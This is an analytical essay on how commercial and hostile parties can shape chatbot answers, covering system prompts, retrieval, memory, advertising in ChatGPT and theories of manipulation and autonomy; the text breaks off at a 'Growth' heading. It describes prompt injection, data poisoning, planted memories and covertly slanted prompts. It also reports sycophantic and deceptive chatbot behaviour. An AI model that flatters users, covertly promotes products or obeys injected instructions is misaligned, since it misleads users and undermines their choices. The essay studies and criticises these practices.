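# Large language manipulation: how commercial and hostile interests shape chatbot answers, and what this does to user autonomy

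## How a chatbot's answer is made and who can shape it

Large language manipulation occurs when a party influences a chatbot's output for its own ends, in a way the user cannot easily see. A chatbot is a program that replies to questions in ordinary language. It composes its replies with a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from a vast amount of text how words tend to follow one another. OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026) that more than 1.2 billion people use its chatbot, ChatGPT, every week to explore ideas, compare options and make decisions. Anyone with something to sell or a story to spread therefore has a reason to care what answers those users get.

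The phrase comes from the media ethicist Patrick Plaisance, who wrote about "large language manipulations" in *Psychology Today* in April 2026. Plaisance was concerned that companies build assistants that flatter their users and feel "frictionless", that people form long-term relationships with chatbots, and that outsiders game the models to get the answers they want. Plaisance called for more ethical deliberation about how firms design AI assistants and how people use them.

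In the study that prompted Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, chatbots were on average 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the existing view of someone asking for advice. Flattering advice about personal conflicts could also leave people less likely to apologise and more convinced that they were right. This happened without interference from advertisers or other outsiders, so Plaisance's phrase covers more than one kind of influence.

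### Persuasion, manipulation, autonomy, personalisation

Persuasion, in the narrow sense used here, is influence that works by giving a person reasons they can weigh. Manipulation is influence that works in some other way, and philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Suppose a student needs a laptop to carry to lectures every day. A chatbot that recommends one because it weighs a kilogram less than the alternatives is persuading the student. If the chatbot claims without any basis that everyone on the course is buying that laptop, it comes closer to manipulation, because it relies on popularity it has invented. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) call this "simulated consensus signalling" in *Unknown Unknowns*, a study of covert agendas in models' output.

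Autonomy is a person's capacity to form beliefs and make choices for reasons they would recognise as their own. Personalisation means fitting an answer to what a company knows or infers about the user. It can serve autonomy, as when a chatbot leaves out the heavy machines because the student once mentioned a bad back. Personalisation can also work against autonomy. Srivastav and colleagues describe models that keep mirroring what a user already believes, which pleases the user and narrows what they hear.

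### Training and tuning

Suppose the student asks ChatGPT, "Which laptop should I buy?" The answer depends partly on training that OpenAI finished long before the question arrived. Training begins with predicting missing words. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first, the model fills the gap more or less at random. Training then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and repeats this over millions of sentences until the predictions improve. The text comes from the public web, OpenAI's partners, users, human trainers and researchers. According to OpenAI, the weights hold patterns, not copies of the pages.

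The model will therefore readily name a laptop that reviewers praised and forum users argued about for years, but not an obscure one. The provider has the most influence at this stage because it picks the sources the model learns from and filters out spam and other unwanted material. A laptop maker can act only indirectly, by publishing a great deal or getting others to write about its products. A hostile actor can attempt data poisoning, which means planting text so that a model learns something false or slanted. OpenAI describes no role for paying advertisers at this stage. The student sees a fluent sentence with no source and cannot trace it to a page, because the model does not store the pages it learned from.

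The old training text still matters when a chatbot searches the web, at least for shopping. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists the response the model generates before it considers new search results as one of the factors in choosing which products to show. A laptop's reputation in the training text can therefore carry over into an answer that looks freshly researched.

The developer then tunes the model. People rate or write sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. This turns a text predictor into an assistant, but it can also teach sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Srivastav and colleagues cite a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew after it endorsed plainly harmful ideas, such as hugging a cactus. A sycophantic model may tell a student who says they are leaning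 towards an expensive gaming computer that it is an excellent choice. This can happen without anyone intending it, but a developer, or an attacker with access to the model, could also tune for it deliberately, and the user would notice only the chatbot's manner of speaking.

### The system prompt

Before the model reads the laptop question, it reads the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the provider. The provider is the company that runs the chatbot, which is often not the company that built the underlying model. For example, a shop can pay to use OpenAI's model in its own chat window. In such cases, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the business that builds on the model (which OpenAI calls the "developer"), then the user's.

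In one of the document's examples, a fictional Acme store tells its assistant not to bring up other stores and to steer customers who ask about them back to Acme's products. If a customer asks for a competitor's product, under OpenAI's rules the assistant should decline and offer to describe Acme's similar ones. If a customer asks it the laptop question, it will recommend a laptop that Acme sells. A customer on Acme's website can probably guess this but can't see the instruction, and OpenAI acknowledges that users "may not be aware of any developer or system messages" and may have different goals from the developer.

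In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI pledges never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages, and to optimise its answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue. The first pledge covers only the products that OpenAI runs. Elsewhere objectivity is a default that another business can override with an explicit instruction. This takes little skill. Srivastav and colleagues produced covertly slanted assistants from two small, unmodified models simply by routing questions on chosen topics to specially written prompts. An advertiser could also reach the student at this point, but only through a provider willing to write the advertiser's wishes into the instructions.

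A system prompt is hard to check from outside, even when the provider is fairly open. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, says in *System prompts* that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used when search is on, as it probably will be for someone who wants current laptop prices. The published text for one model, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), opens with a long account of Anthropic's own products, for use if the person asks, before it turns to safety, tone, even-handedness and other matters. That account hardly matters to a laptop buyer, but it might matter to someone asking which chatbot to subscribe to.

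### Retrieved pages

Laptop ranges and prices change too fast for training to keep up, so the chatbot will usually look them up. In this process, called retrieval, the system fetches web pages or documents while answering and adds their text to the model's input. For shopping questions, OpenAI also uses structured product data, such as prices and descriptions, from merchants and other third parties. The company says that neither advertising nor its partnerships influence which products appear.

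The student sees a row of laptops with pictures, prices and perhaps a label such as "Budget-friendly". ChatGPT generates that label, which may reflect frequent mentions of good value in reviews, and the laptop may not have the lowest price. The review summaries draw on public reviews that OpenAI has not verified. The price shown first is typically from the first merchant listed, which may not be the cheapest. OpenAI explains all of this on a help page, but little of it is apparent from the label.

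Outsiders have more ways to shape the answer here than anywhere else. A laptop seller can apply to send OpenAI a direct product feed, and ChatGPT already has product data from merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify. A business can also practise generative engine optimisation, which means writing or arranging web content so that chatbots cite or recommend it. Some of this is simply publishing clear and accurate specifications. A hostile actor can go further and try prompt injection, which means placing text in a link, page or document so that the model treats it as an instruction, for example to rank one brand first.

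OpenAI's rules address the last of these. The *Model Spec* gives text from web pages no authority, so a command hidden in a laptop review should have no effect, though the company lists malicious instructions on websites among the ways a model can go wrong. But the rule concerns commands, and a fake review can give the model false information without containing any commands. A model that answers from retrieved pages relies on them for its facts. In one experiment, chatbots passed on an invented disease as real.

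Links to sources give the student some protection if they are complete, but they may not be. PPC Land's trade-press report *ChatGPT shopping features expand to German users* describes a second, internal search that ChatGPT runs once it has identified particular products. This search supplies ratings, prices and merchant details for the answer, but the user does not see its sources.

### Memory and the user's own words

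A chatbot can recommend different laptops to two students who type the same question, because it has stored different things about them. Its memory consists of facts and instructions that it keeps about a user and reuses in later conversations. OpenAI gives the example of a user shopping for dog costumes. If the user has mentioned disliking clowns, ChatGPT may leave out clown costumes, which may be a mistake. The company's more thorough shopping tool goes further, using past conversations and memory to put together a "personalized buyer's guide", according to the announcement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Shopping Research Assistant In ChatGPT*.

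Users can't easily spot an omission of this kind because they never see the laptop that was left out. The stored items are easier to inspect. Since August 2026, Claude's settings have listed everything the chatbot remembers, and users can edit or delete any entry, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*; memory is on by default for individual plans. The provider decides what the system stores and how the system uses it. An outsider who plants an entry gains influence over later conversations as well as the present one, which a web page cannot offer.

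The next input is the prompt, the message that the user types. It is the only input the user fully controls, and it can matter a great deal. OpenAI reports, for example, that ChatGPT gives price more weight when the user names a budget. Users have less control when someone else wrote the prompt, as when they copy it from a website or follow a link that fills it in. Experimenters have found that swapping a few words for synonyms can change which brands a model mentions.

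A sentence has several plausible continuations, and a model chooses among them partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers, as OpenAI notes. A student whose chatbot names one brand on Monday and another on Tuesday cannot tell from the answers whether anyone interfered. Researchers face a similar problem, as Srivastav and colleagues found when the covert patterns they were looking for appeared in some repeats of their tests but not others.

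### The screen

The provider designs the screen on which the finished answer appears, and that design also influences the user. A list of three laptops shapes the student's choice before the student has read about any of them. *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (Chaudhary and Penn, 2024) discusses this as choice architecture, the arrangement of options to favour some outcomes. It argues that a language model can rearrange the options continually, both within a conversation and from one conversation to the next. People think of themselves as prompting the model, but the paper says that models also "prompt back".

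The screen is also where paying advertisers officially enter the process. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, and by October it offered them in 89 countries. They are shown to adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the student would see the laptop answer and, beneath it, perhaps a clearly labelled advertisement. A separate system picks the advertisement by its expected relevance and the advertiser's bid. It considers the current conversation and may also use past chats and memory, unless the user has switched this off. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of someone researching recipes, who might see advertisements for meal kits or grocery delivery.

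Information therefore flows from the conversation to the advertisement. OpenAI says that none flows the other way, a commitment it calls "answer independence", and that the chat model cannot see the advertisement unless the user chooses to share it. These are OpenAI's own claims about its systems. If they are true, advertisers can affect what surrounds a recommendation but not the recommendation itself. Chaudhary and Penn had foreseen advertising that is inserted into the conversation when certain words come up, or a model that acts as a brand's spokesperson. Users would find that kind of advertising much harder to tell from advice.

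### Manipulating the model and manipulating the user

Plaisance's phrase combines two things that should be distinguished. The first is manipulating the model, which means interfering at one of the points above to get output that the model would not otherwise produce. The word has a technical sense here, as when an engineer manipulates a control, because a model has no autonomy in the relevant sense for anyone to undermine. The second is manipulating the user through the model, where the word is ethically loaded. Outsiders who game a chatbot are manipulating the model, often in the hope of manipulating its users. Flattery and long-term attachment are forms of user manipulation from the start.

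A company can steer a chatbot's answer without manipulating the user. For example, a small laptop manufacturer might rewrite its website purely so that chatbots will pick it up. The specifications are true, ChatGPT now includes the laptop in its answer, and a student reads that the battery lasts fourteen hours and buys it for that reason. The manufacturer has steered the model, but the student has still chosen for a reason they can weigh and would recognise as their own. Dishonest steering can also fail to manipulate the user, as when the student follows the link, finds a page of invented reviews and buys something else.

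The second can happen without the first, when a chatbot works exactly as its provider designed it. 404 Media's *New study reveals the manipulative dark patterns of AI chatbots* covers research that applies the term "dark patterns", meaning designs that work against their users' interests, to chatbots that exploit habits such as returning a favour or warming to a friendly voice. The researchers think such designs can sway even people who know they are talking to a machine. If so, telling users that they are talking to a machine would not fully solve the problem, and neither would security measures that only keep intruders out of the model.

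It is harder to establish how often deployed chatbots manipulate people in this second sense. Srivastav and colleagues wrote five prompts for each of ten categories of covert influence, including commercial manipulation, and tried each set on three publicly available models. Every model produced at least one output that human annotators judged to fit the category. The researchers chose prompts likely to elicit the behaviour and claim only that it exists. Some of their evidence is weak even for that claim. Their example of commercial manipulation comes from a very small model that, when asked to choose between two makes of car, wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet", which could as easily be an error as promotion. They also cite a clearer case from press reports, in which mental health support apps were instructed to promote drug sales without telling users that this was advertising.

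## The argument that hidden influence undermines autonomy

Someone who asks one of those mental health apps about poor sleep may get the name of a drug in reply. If the company behind the app is secretly promoting that drug, many people would say that it has wronged the user, even if the drug works. A common explanation is that the company has interfered with the user's autonomy. The argument runs as follows:

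1. The user takes the answer as made for them, in response to their question and for their benefit.
2. A third party has shaped the answer for its own ends.
3. The user cannot see this, and so cannot discount the answer as they would discount a sales pitch.
4. A choice based on the answer therefore rests on reasons that the user did not get to judge.
5. Such a choice is not fully the user's own, so the hidden influence undermines their autonomy.

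The same steps apply if the provider, rather than a third party, shapes the answer for its own ends. Researchers can test whether users trust an answer, whether anyone has interfered with it and whether users can tell. Step 4 is philosophically difficult because people fail to notice many of the things that influence them, and it is not obvious why this should mean they have not judged their own reasons.

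The argument is older than today's chatbots. *The Ethical Issues of Social Media Companies and the Attention Economy* (McCann, O'Brolchain and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 works on social media. Forty of them discuss threats to autonomy, and manipulation is the most common threat, appearing in 21.

Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to chatbots in *LLM Whisperer*. They write that a company could subtly reword the prompts it suggests to users, which would look like a personalised service while undermining users' autonomy. They assert this effect on autonomy but did not measure it. Their experiment recorded which brands people noticed and would pick in an imagined purchase. An honest review can also change which brand someone picks, so whether a changed choice shows a loss of autonomy depends on how the change came about.

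### The look of personal advice

A customer in a laptop shop knows that the salesperson wants to sell something, and can trust the advice less accordingly. A student who asks a chatbot for laptop advice sees no seller. The answer mentions their budget and their lectures, so it seems to be based on their own needs.

People also tend to trust chatbots that seem human. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, cites a study in which giving a chatbot a name, a face and a sociable style increased users' trust and satisfaction. Krook thinks the risk of manipulation is especially high when the company and the user want different things, for example when the company wants profit and the user wants emotional support. Krook is writing about therapeutic chatbots. A student comparing laptops is less vulnerable than someone in distress, but both will take advice more readily from a source they trust.

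Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, discuss a related technique, native advertising, in which advertisements imitate the articles or posts around them. People read such an advertisement as news unless they are unusually vigilant. A vigilant reader can learn to spot these advertisements, but this is harder when someone has covertly shaped a chatbot's answer, because the same sentence may both advise and promote.

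An answer can look personal even when nobody has tailored the influence to the user. For example, a reworded prompt on a website pushes everyone who copies it towards the same brand. Tailoring adds a risk, because someone who knows a person's weaknesses can exploit them. Susser and colleagues give the example of a leaked Facebook document from 2017, which reportedly described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless" so that advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook denied offering this kind of targeting.

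It is unclear how much tailoring adds to the power of a message. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, note that some studies have found only a limited advantage. The autonomy argument does not depend on the size of this advantage, only on the user's belief that the answer is for them.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues defend step 4 most directly. In their example, the manager of a car dealership wants her staff to work late. She can persuade them by pointing out that they would earn more commission or by offering overtime pay, or she can coerce them by threatening to dismiss them. In each case the staff know what she is doing and decide with that in mind. Manipulation, by contrast, is a hidden influence on someone's decision-making. It can work through beliefs, desires, emotions or habits, and it need not involve falsehood.

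Susser and colleagues give two examples involving a person who loves martinis but should not drink. In the first, friends put fine martinis in front of the person, who gives in. The friends have behaved badly, but they have not manipulated anyone, because the drinker knew what they were doing and could resist. In the second, friends secretly agree to post articles about alcohol and weight gain where the person will see them, and the person decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though the articles may be accurate and the decision is good.

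Susser and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence can weigh it against other considerations or guard against it, and whatever they then decide is their own decision. People who do not know about it are deliberating without a relevant fact, and may also act on someone else's reasons while believing that the reasons are theirs. This view of autonomy requires only that people could give a rough account of why they acted, and could stand by it. They do not have to be perfectly rational or free of outside influence.

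The account also requires that someone intend the influence to stay hidden, so influence that people miss by accident is not manipulation. Because it is hard to prove that a particular person was swayed, Susser and colleagues concentrate on "manipulative practices", which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, even if they don't always succeed.

### Careless influence

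Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation can happen in plain view. In one of Klenk's examples, Zaire, who works in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they are appearing and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her lack of interest in having children. Klenk thinks the marketers are manipulating her. Susser and colleagues would presumably reply, as they do to similar cases, that someone who sees an influence and could resist it, but still gives in, has simply acted on bad reasons.

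Intuitions about Zaire may differ, but Klenk has another objection that does not rely on them. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride, and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation must be hidden, the salesman has not manipulated the buyer. Had the buyer been less alert, the same behaviour would have been manipulation. Klenk finds it odd that this should depend on the victim's alertness. Requiring manipulation to be hidden also makes victims partly responsible for preventing it, and makes it tempting to educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators. This is a good objection to defining manipulation as successfully hidden influence. It has less force against the idea of manipulative practices, since the salesman's tactic could be a manipulative practice even when it fails.

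Klenk argues instead that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. In Klenk's example, a meditation app sends its users reminders. The designers are manipulating users if they would have chosen the same reminders, perhaps to increase use of the app, even if these gave users no insight into why they might meditate. This is true even if there are excellent reasons to meditate, because the designers do not care whether the reminders reveal them.

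This definition covers much ordinary selling, as Klenk acknowledges. Klenk does not use "manipulation" as a term of condemnation and suspects that manipulation is often permissible, for instance when parents deal with young children. Anyone who adopts this account therefore needs a further argument to show that a particular case is wrong. Carelessness does not always damage autonomy either, because a careless method can happen to give people good reasons.

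### Trickery, pressure and bypassed reason

Other philosophers define manipulation by what it does to a person's thinking. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), groups most theories under three ideas.

One definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking would be a clear case, if such messages worked. But very little influence is like that, and even a guilt trip gives its target something to think about. Philosophers could loosen the definition to include any influence that is not rational, but it would then cover dressing smartly for a job interview.

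Another view is that manipulation is a kind of trickery. In Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. The result might be a false belief, unwarranted guilt, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. Philosophers disagree about whether the manipulator must consider the resulting state of mind faulty or whether it must actually be faulty.

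The remaining idea is that manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. A doctor applies this kind of pressure by making it clear they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and a teenager does so by nagging for a new phone. Because trickery does not explain these cases well and pressure does not explain deception, some philosophers say manipulation can be either. This view covers more examples but leaves it unclear what trickery and pressure have in common.

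A recent proposal by Massimo Renzo, discussed in the encyclopedia, comes closer to the autonomy argument. According to Renzo (2025), manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. This interference can lead people to do the right thing for the wrong reason. A student who buys a good laptop because a chatbot falsely said it was popular could therefore have been manipulated, even though the laptop suits them.

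### Four cases

The definitions given by Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Noggle all predate ChatGPT, so the verdicts below apply their accounts to cases that they did not have in mind. In each case a student is using a chatbot to choose a laptop:

- **A labelled advertisement.** The chatbot gives its answer, and a clearly marked advertisement for a laptop appears underneath.
- **A reworded prompt.** The student copies a prompt from a website. The site's owner has changed a few words so that chatbots will name a certain brand more often.
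- **A planted memory.** The student once followed a link that made the chatbot store an instruction to favour a certain brand. Weeks later, this affects its recommendation.
- **A flattering reply.** The student mentions leaning towards an expensive gaming computer, and the chatbot calls it an excellent choice. No outsider is involved.

| Case | Hidden influence | Careless influence | Trickery |
|---|---|---|---|
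| Labelled advertisement | No, unless hidden targeting exploits a weakness | Yes, if the advertiser cares only about sales | No, if it is truthful and its emotional appeal is fair |
| Reworded prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes, because it passes off promotion as neutral help |
| Planted memory | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the same reason |
| Flattering reply | Only if someone means to hide the influence | Yes, if the provider rewards pleasing replies regardless of what they reveal | Disputed |

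If manipulation must be hidden, the label on the advertisement makes a large difference, because the student knows that a company has paid for the space and wants to sell a laptop. But if a system had picked the advertisement because the student sounded anxious about falling behind, the student would probably not realise this even with the label, and the case would resemble the alleged targeting of teenagers on Facebook.

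On Klenk's account, whether an advertiser is manipulating people depends on how it chose the message, not on the label. An advertiser who mentions battery life to help students judge the laptop is not manipulating them, but one who tries twenty slogans and keeps whichever sells most is, even if that slogan also mentions battery life.

The accounts agree about the reworded prompt and the planted memory. The website's owner chose the wording because it makes chatbots name the brand, and relies on the student not knowing this. If the owner sincerely believes that the brand is the best, the owner is not tricking the student about the laptop, but is still tricking the student about the prompt. The planted memory is similar, except that the student could find the entry in the chatbot's settings. The influence is still hardly open, since a student who has forgotten the link has no reason to look.

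The accounts disagree most about flattery. If a developer tunes a model to flatter people so they keep using it, and presents the replies as honest advice, the influence is hidden. If the flattery is an accident of training on people's ratings, nobody is hiding anything. Klenk's account can still apply, because a provider may reward replies that people like without caring whether those replies help them think. It would not apply to a provider that was trying to remove the flattery, even if some remained.

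It is hard to say whether flattery is trickery. Flattery may make the student more confident than the choice deserves, which is a faulty state of mind. But if trickery requires the manipulator to regard that state as faulty, it is unclear whose opinion counts, because nobody at the company knows about the student or the gaming computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists charm offensives among the tactics that do not seem to involve trickery.

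None of the four cases involves much pressure, since the student can ignore the advertisement or the recommendation without penalty. A companion chatbot that reproached lonely users whenever they tried to leave would be a better example of pressure. The four cases also don't literally bypass reason, because the student still thinks about which laptop to buy.

So we can condemn outsiders who secretly reword prompts or plant memories without first settling the theory of manipulation. The theory matters more for advertising and flattery, where the provider's own business is at stake.

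### Ordinary influences and hidden ones

Critics of the autonomy argument can point out that all influence is partly hidden. Nobody knows everything that has shaped their preferences or can trace a chatbot's answer through its training. In a version of this problem that Susser and colleagues discuss, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks how much a government would have to disclose about graphic warnings on cigarette packets before their influence stopped being hidden. It would be absurd to require every packet to carry an explanation of how the warning works psychologically.

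Susser and colleagues reply that people get by with reliable assumptions. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung assumes that health officials are trying to discourage smoking, and does not need to know more. If the alcohol industry had bribed the government to introduce the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking instead, that assumption would be false, and smokers would rightly feel manipulated. By the same reasoning, a student does not need to know how a language model works, but does need to be right in assuming that nobody has rigged the recommendation.

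A related defence is that influence is inevitable. A chatbot has to name some laptop first, so on this view a company does nothing wrong by arranging for it to be theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges", which steer people by changing how options are presented. It describes a man on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse him.

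These replies are convincing for now, but the appeal to reliable assumptions is weak because assumptions change. If covert promotion became so common that everybody expected it, chatbot answers would no longer violate anyone's assumptions, and the influence would arguably no longer be hidden. Yet it would be strange to say that the problem had gone away, since users would be warier but still unable to tell which answers to distrust. Klenk's account avoids this difficulty because a company's carelessness does not depend on what users expect.

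### Whether the user still chooses

A student who gets a rigged recommendation can still read the specifications, compare prices and buy something else. Susser and colleagues agree that the person still chooses, but they locate the harm to autonomy in the process of choosing. They think manipulation can occur even when the person would have made the same choice without it. In support, they quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better.

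But the objection does show that hidden influence undermines autonomy more in some cases than in others. If a chatbot accurately reports that a laptop weighs 1.2 kilograms and has a fourteen-hour battery, the student can judge those reasons but cannot judge why the chatbot listed this laptop and not another. Jones and Bergen similarly give the selective use of facts as an example of how rational persuasion can shade into manipulation. Hidden influence therefore does the most damage when the user leaves the whole comparison to the chatbot, and much less when the user also consults other sources.

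This also explains why the small manufacturer that rewrote its website for chatbots did not wrong its customers. People already assume that companies write their websites to attract attention, and the manufacturer did not interfere with anything customers took to be independent. The friends who posted articles about alcohol may also have used accurate information, but they disguised a plan to influence one person as ordinary posts.

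### Whether manipulation needs intent

A language model may not intend anything. Jones and Bergen describe a dispute between researchers who think models can have intentions and others who think models only learn patterns in the form of language. If manipulation requires intent, a chatbot may seem unable to manipulate anyone.

This does not matter much when a person uses the chatbot as a tool to influence users. Susser and colleagues require someone to intend the influence to be hidden, and a website owner who rewords a prompt or someone who plants a memory does intend that. According to Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Noggle's theory also requires the influence to be intentional. These people can meet that requirement too.

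The difficulty arises when a model flatters or misleads people without anyone instructing it to. Jones and Bergen describe two approaches researchers take. Some define deception by its effects instead of requiring intent, so any system whose output leads to false beliefs is deceptive. This avoids speculating about machines' minds, but it groups innocent errors with systematic attempts to mislead. Others look for a substitute for intent in a model's behaviour or training. Jones and Bergen use "strategic deception" for a system that can produce true output but produces false output when rewards or instructions favour it. A model that praised bad plans only because its training rewarded praise could meet a similar test for manipulation.

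Klenk raises the possibility that machines can only manipulate people, because machines cannot aim to reveal reasons to anyone. In 2021, Klenk supported this by arguing that most AI systems could not understand causes, let alone reasons. This is no longer a good argument, because today's models can explain at length why a laptop would or would not suit someone. Whether a model cares about giving reasons is a separate question, and it is still as hard as the question about intentions.

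Lawmakers can also avoid the question of intent. *On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 European Parliament amendment to a draft of the EU's AI Act. The amendment extended a passage about banning systems intended to distort people's behaviour so that it also covered systems that had this effect, whatever the provider intended.

Intent matters more for blame than for the effect on the user. A student who acts on undeserved praise is equally misinformed whether or not the developer planned it. Susser and colleagues think that accidental influences are unlikely to undermine people's sense that their decisions are their own, because everyone expects some accidental influence. That seems right about how people would feel. The student might feel let down by a faulty product, but not used by anyone. However, once a provider knows that its model flatters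 people and keeps it that way because they come back more often, the provider is influencing them deliberately.

### Covert influence that helps

Some hidden influences do people good, as the articles about alcohol did. Susser and colleagues claim that manipulation always does some harm to autonomy, and that its benefits must outweigh this harm for it to be justified. They accept, for example, that it could be right to manipulate a kidnapper to save the victim. They also suggest that people may tolerate more interference when shopping than when deciding how to vote.

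Some evidence suggests that chatbots can influence people for the better. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 people in the United States talk to one of six language models. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. The researchers compared the resulting changes of opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens read balanced material, debated it and questioned experts. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to shift in similar directions after the chatbot conversations and after the polls, but the control group showed no such association.

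This is a useful reply to anyone who thinks all chatbot influence is suspect. It does not defend covert influence, because the participants knew what they were discussing and no hidden sponsor had shaped the answers. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that similar changes of opinion may have come about in different ways. For instance, the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the chatbot conversations did not.

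Covert help also has a practical drawback, because the person cannot correct the helper's mistakes about what they want. A chatbot that silently leaves heavy laptops out of its recommendations because of a student's bad back may keep doing so after the student has recovered. If it mentions the reason, the student gets the same help and can say when the back problem is gone.

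## The argument that advertising can be kept apart from answers

The autonomy argument is against influence that users cannot see. A provider can try to address it by selling advertisements openly and keeping them out of the answers, which is what OpenAI says it does with ChatGPT. If OpenAI keeps its promise of answer independence, a student who asks about laptops gets the same advice they would have got anyway, with an advertisement underneath that they can recognise and ignore.

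### OpenAI's case

OpenAI explained its plans in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), a month before the first tests. It says it wants everyone to have a capable AI assistant, and that advertising lets more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, made the same case in Davos that week. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026), she said the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay".

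OpenAI adopted five principles for its advertising. Under these principles, advertising must support the mission of making AI more accessible. Answers depend on what is most helpful to the user, and advertisements are always labelled and separate from answers. Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them user data. Users can turn off personalisation, clear the data used for advertisements, or avoid advertisements altogether. OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

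OpenAI also thinks good advertisements help people, because they can introduce them to products or small businesses they would never have found. It believes it can align its own incentives with what users want because it is building its advertising platform from scratch around these principles.

ChatGPT users can avoid advertisements by upgrading to the Plus or Pro plan, or by staying on the free plan and accepting fewer messages and the loss of some tools, such as image generation. When someone on this restricted version reaches a limit, ChatGPT may show a banner with a button to bring the advertisements back. The Go plan, which cost $8 a month when it launched in the United States, also includes advertisements. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a news analysis from deeplearning.ai, notes that OpenAI has promised always to offer an ad-free plan but has not ruled out advertisements on other paid plans.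 Users who can't afford a better subscription must therefore choose between advertisements and a less useful chatbot.

### From conversation to advertisement

Suppose the student is on the free plan and asks which laptop to buy. An advertisement reaches the screen in roughly these steps:

1. A laptop maker writes a headline and a description, supplies an image and a link, and sets the most it will pay. It can add "context hints", which describe the conversations where its product might be relevant. These guide the matching but do not guarantee a place in any particular conversation.
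2. OpenAI checks whether the conversation is suitable. It does not show advertisements to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be, in the private mode called Temporary Chat, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics.
3. The advertising system interprets the conversation and finds advertisements that might fit.
4. An auction picks the winner.
5. The advertisement appears below ChatGPT's answer with a label, the advertiser's name and its logo. The student can hide it, report it or ask why it appeared.
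6. The advertiser pays, either for views or for clicks, and receives totals that do not identify anyone.

The third step uses its own language model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that the system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. It then looks for advertisements with similar numbers, while a specially trained language model selects candidates based on the chat. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that this model can track what a user wants over several messages. A student who mentioned three messages ago that they carry the laptop to lectures could therefore see an advertisement for a light one.

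OpenAI describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the usual version of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the advertiser with the highest result wins but pays only enough to beat the runner-up. Say one company bids $5 a click for a gaming computer with a relevance score of 0.4, and another bids $3 for a light laptop with a score of 0.8. The results are 2.0 and 2.4, so the laptop wins and its maker pays $2.50 a click. Higher relevance lets an advertiser win with a lower bid, but a high enough bid can make up for low relevance. The gaming company could have won by bidding more than $6.

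OpenAI runs the whole ad auction itself. One of its advertising executives said in an interview in AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* that outside ad-buying firms bring budgets but do not choose which ad appears, because OpenAI does not share users' conversations with them.

This design supports part of the promise. The advertising and reply systems are separate enough that, according to EconoTimes, a fault in the advertising system does not delay replies. But the advertising system reads the conversation, and when personalisation is on, OpenAI may use ChatGPT's replies to select advertisements. If ChatGPT suggests that the student consider a gaming computer, that advice can affect which advertisement appears next, and so how much OpenAI earns.

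The promise to keep conversations private also covers less than it may seem to, because a company can keep conversations from advertisers and still exchange other user data with outside companies. Advertisers can send OpenAI information about what people bought after clicking an ad. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* reports that the policy of 30 April 2026 was the first to state this explicitly. The same policy says that OpenAI shares user information with outside marketing partners for advertising elsewhere.

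### Growth

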